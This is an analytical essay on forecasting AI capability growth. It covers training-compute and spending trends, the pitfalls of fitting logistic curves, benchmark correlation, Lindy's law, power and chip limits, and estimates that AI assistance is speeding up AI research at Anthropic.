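Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index for this doubling rate, which amounts to 5.3-fold growth a year. The index also reports that training data doubles every eight months and the electrical power used for training doubles every year.

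More recent figures mostly describe chips and spending. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity that new chips add each quarter, a more sensitive measure, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

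Spending at the leading companies has grown faster than that. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year.

Revenue helps to pay for this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the combined revenue growth of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold so far in 2026. He points out that OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Combined growth can speed up even if each company keeps growing at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. But the total can't grow faster than 10-fold a year unless one of the companies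 speeds up.

Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, but they can't be counted the way chips can. The price of a given level of AI performance is one rough indicator of algorithmic progress. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says this price is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Cheaper chips and price competition also lower it, so better algorithms account for only part of the fall.

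Much of the extra training behind reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to generate all those attempts, so capacity for running models matters as well as raw compute. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold for agent-like work, compared with 2.6-fold growth in raw compute.

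Within one reinforcement learning run, performance may follow an S-curve as compute increases. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the share of problems solved as a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute both closely matched the data they were fitted to. Which one better predicted later results varied between runs and benchmarks. The gain from added compute also differed with the training material. On the competition mathematics test AIME 2024, the fitted gain per unit of log compute was 9.52 points for a run on mathematics and code, compared with 5.66 for the other run.

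### A change in compute growth that looks like a ceiling

An invented example shows what happens when one driver changes pace. Suppose that ability A rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute C, with no upper limit:

A(t) = 10 + 10 log₁₀[C(t)/C(0)]

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, ability rises by 6.5 points a year. If compute growth then falls to 2-fold a year after four years, ability rises by 3.0 points a year from then on. The slope drops by 54%, but ability still rises linearly.

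A least-squares logistic fit to nine exact yearly readings, from year 0 to year 8, gives a ceiling of 48.8 and an inflection point at year 2.3, well before compute growth changed. Ability is 48.2 at year 8 and passes the fitted ceiling less than three months later.

Reversing the two growth rates gives the opposite error:

| | Growth slows (4.5-fold, then 2-fold) | Growth speeds up (2-fold, then 4.5-fold) |
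|---|---|---|
| R² of the logistic fit | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Fitted ceiling | 48.8 | about 150 |
| True ceiling | none | none |
| Fitted ability at year 12 | 48.6 | about 83 |
| True ability at year 12 | 60.2 | 74.3 |

After the speed-up, true ability rises steadily by 6.5 points a year. The fitted curve keeps accelerating until about year 11, when it rises by nearly 9 points a year. An exponential fitted to the same nine readings does even worse, predicting about 105 at year 12.

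These readings contain no noise, so better measurement would not help. Both curves stay within 1.5 points of the data. The error comes from attributing a change in the driver to the shape of the growth law.

If the logarithm of METR's time horizon followed ability in this way, the same slowdown would lengthen the doubling time from, say, 4 months to 8.7 months, but the horizon would still grow exponentially.

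Plotting ability against log compute instead of the date removes the problem, because the readings lie on one straight line in both cases. The forecaster still has to predict compute, but can do so from chip orders and budgets.

However, watching one driver isn't enough. Growth in new chip capacity fell from 6-fold to 2.5-fold a year, a kink about as large on a logarithmic scale as the one in the invented example. A forecaster who relied on that example would have expected AI progress to slow after 2023. Instead, progress on Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizon sped up. The leading companies' spending kept growing 3- to 4-fold a year, and reinforcement learning gave them a new way to turn compute into ability.

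### Shared shocks and a single history

In de Vladar and Pen's model, random shocks disturb the growth rate, and their effects carry over into later growth. Breakthroughs and shortages affect AI in much the same way. A chip shortage delays every model that would have used those chips, and every later model can build on a new training method.

A shock to the growth rate matters more than a shock to the level because its effect keeps growing. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in performance and a trend roughly two to three times as fast. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise in the slope from 6 to 14 points a year adds 16 points after two years, while a one-off 5-point jump still adds only 5.

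Nor do more benchmarks provide more histories. They test the same models, so a breakthrough raises scores on many of them together. If n series depart from their trends with a correlation of ρ between any two, they contain only as much information about the common trend as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent series. With 41 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.24. The correlation here is invented, but scores do move together. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across their benchmarks. Only one of the three rose clearly with training compute.

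Different companies aren't independent repeats of the same history, since they buy chips from the same few suppliers and copy one another's methods. More releases per year reduce measurement error but don't change the ε/√T limit on estimating a growth rate, because T is the length of the one history we have.

AI forecasters have an advantage over de Vladar and Pen's imaginary ecologist, who faced white noise that was unpredictable by definition. They can partly anticipate compute growth, because companies plan data centres and order chips well before they train the models that will use them. If differences in compute growth accounted for half the variance in the yearly growth of ability, knowing compute growth in advance would cut the typical forecast error by 29%.

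In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that compute trends and capital investment have real predictive value, but they recommend using forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They also recommend conditional forecasts, such as how a timeline would change if investment fell. A trend fitted only against date can't provide such a forecast because it doesn't include investment as a variable.

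However, AI companies don't publish the most direct measure, the compute used to train each model, so outsiders have to infer it from spending and chip sales. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges companies to publish their training compute, which they know and could share at once.

### Tests on later models

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison tested eight curves the way a forecaster would use them. The researchers fitted the curves, made predictions, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. Before seeing the results, they chose average prediction error over the next six months as their main metric, and they also checked horizons of 3, 9 and 12 months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures of ability.

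Epoch AI compared curves ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date. To test the ranking, it dropped single models or blocks of data and checked whether a different curve ranked first. Several curves that bend upwards often came close to the top. Epoch AI therefore concluded that progress had sped up but that the data could not determine the current growth rate.

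The success of the paired lines is a small piece of evidence for modelling causes, since a model's line depends on how its developers trained it rather than on its release date. But the label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer, and the test can't separate their effects. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose the candidates, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought to draw the second line.

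Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up focus on programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to work that a program can't easily check.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index on 9 November 2026, compared with the previous record of 169. Extending Epoch AI's September trend line to that date gives about 168, so the new model was about five months ahead of the line, at about the upper end of the 90% interval. Its score ended the summer's pause in new records, but one score is weak evidence about whether the slope has changed.

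Zhang and colleagues replaced the date with compute. They collected scores for about 5,000 language models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute, which is the compute used before reinforcement learning and other later training. The curve was a sigmoid in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

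q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz)

Here y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, rather than minimising squared errors. The heavier penalty pushes the curve up to the 98th percentile.

The researchers checked whether the relationship was stable by dividing the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitting the curve to one period and testing it on the next. On average, the share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points. The average difference was 2.4 points for a more flexible curve and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

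Zhang and colleagues call the relationships comparatively stable on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. That result is looser than it sounds, because the share could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

On hard mathematics problems, later models kept scoring above the curve. The estimated best score attainable by a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Someone extrapolating from early mathematics scores at that model size would have predicted a low ceiling, but better training later raised the attainable score well above it.

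Fitting against compute instead of time thus accounts for changes in compute but not in training methods. The tests also covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, to avoid extrapolation, so they don't show that the sigmoid would predict the performance of a model ten times larger than any before it. And because the horizontal axis leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, a company could move a model far above the curve by using more compute for that stage.

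### Arguments about when growth will bend

In Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but he objects to people who treat this as a reason to expect the end now. He argues that the best way to predict the end is to understand the process. A forecaster who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it has a basis for estimating the ceiling that case counts alone don't provide.

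His example from technology is the airspeed record. Three or four generations of engines each improved until they neared their limits, and then a better kind replaced them. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because ramjets had reached their limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An engineer could have estimated the ramjet's limit, and an economist could have estimated whether anyone would fund a successor. He thinks AI forecasters understand data centres and their costs fairly well, but don't know how long researchers will keep finding new methods or why more compute makes models better.

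Alexander recommends Lindy's law for a process that nobody understands. This is the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. One way to derive it is to assume that we are equally likely to be observing the process at any point in its life. The chance that the process continues for at least x times its present age is then 1/(1 + x). The median remaining life therefore equals the present age. The mean is infinite, so "on average" has to refer to the median.

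The answer depends heavily on when the process began:

| Start of the trend | Age in November 2026 | 25% chance of ending by | 50% chance of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 years | mid-2029 | mid-2034 |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.2 years | August 2027 | early 2029 |

The upper row applies if the whole rise in time horizons is one process. If reinforcement learning started a new, faster process, the lower row applies to the present pace. Lindy's law gives no way to choose between them. It is a good argument against being confident that a plateau is imminent, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility, since even the upper row gives a one-in-four chance that the trend ends within about two and a half years.

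There is also an argument for showing growth level off, because an exponential with no end will eventually be wrong, and people who see one may make plans that depend on it continuing. A forecaster who doesn't know where the limit is can still state how far ahead the exponential is meant to hold, or give a wide range for the ceiling. Either is more honest than an open-ended line and avoids the false precision of a fitted ceiling.

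Physical limits are the best reason to expect some slowdown. If the compute for the largest training runs grows 5.3-fold a year while the world's total capacity grows 3.3-fold, the largest run's share of the total rises by 60% a year. Starting from an assumed 2%, that share would reach 100% in a little over eight years. If total capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate of recent additions, it would take about five years. Growth in training compute must therefore slow before then, unless chip production speeds up. Slowing to 3.3-fold would reduce the yearly gain in log compute by 28%, and slowing to 2.5-fold by 45%.

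Power sets a similar limit. If the power used by the largest training runs doubled every year, it would grow from 100 megawatts today to about 100 gigawatts in ten years, around a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. Power has grown more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer, but neither trend is guaranteed to continue.

These limits would slow the rise in ability rather than cause a plateau. If compute growth in the invented example fell to 1.3-fold a year, ability would still rise by 1.1 points a year, or 17% of the original pace. Better algorithms could add to that. Predicting a ceiling on ability itself would require different evidence, such as evidence that more compute had stopped helping.

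### AI help with AI research

AI help with research could make the curve steeper, and METR has tried to measure this effect at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

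That interval comes from one way of analysing the data. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

With only about a year of faster growth, it is also hard to tell a new slope from a one-time jump. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year, the slope may have nearly doubled, or a single advance may have added 9 points to an unchanged trend. The following year's gain would be 19 points in the first case and 10 in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, but argues that the scores of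 its unreleased models rule this out.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

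If the rate of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, treats ability as depending on "effective compute", the product of training compute and gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two factors add. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute growth stays the same, algorithms must contribute three units a year instead of one to double the total from two to four.

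Cotra allows for some uncertainty and assumes that algorithmic progress has become two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, so labour has to speed up by more than progress does. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so the labour speed-up has to be four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which brings her rough estimate of the labour speed-up to about ten times today. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

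Other evidence points the same way but suggests smaller effects. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR has doubts about the size of these numbers. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output if the quality of each line hasn't changed, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

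Narrow tests show the largest gains. Tom's Hardware describes an exercise in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Training code is only part of research, so this result doesn't mean that research as a whole became 52 times as fast.

The effect could compound. Let g be the rate at which ability grows. If every extra unit of ability multiplies the speed of research by the same factor, g rises at a rate of ag², where a measures the strength of the feedback. If the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers g at a relative rate of ρ, the result is

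dg/dt = g(ag − ρ)

This is de Vladar and Pen's equation without the noise, with a in place of θ. Growth speeds up if ag is larger than ρ and fades if ag is smaller.

Suppose that one unit of ability is a year's progress at the old pace, that g is now 2, and that research speed doubles with every two units gained. Then a is 0.35. With no rise in difficulty, g would become infinite in 1.4 years, so the equation would have to fail before then. Growth would still accelerate if ρ were 0.6 per year but would slow down if ρ were 0.8, even though the present rate is the same in both cases.

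Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate ρ.
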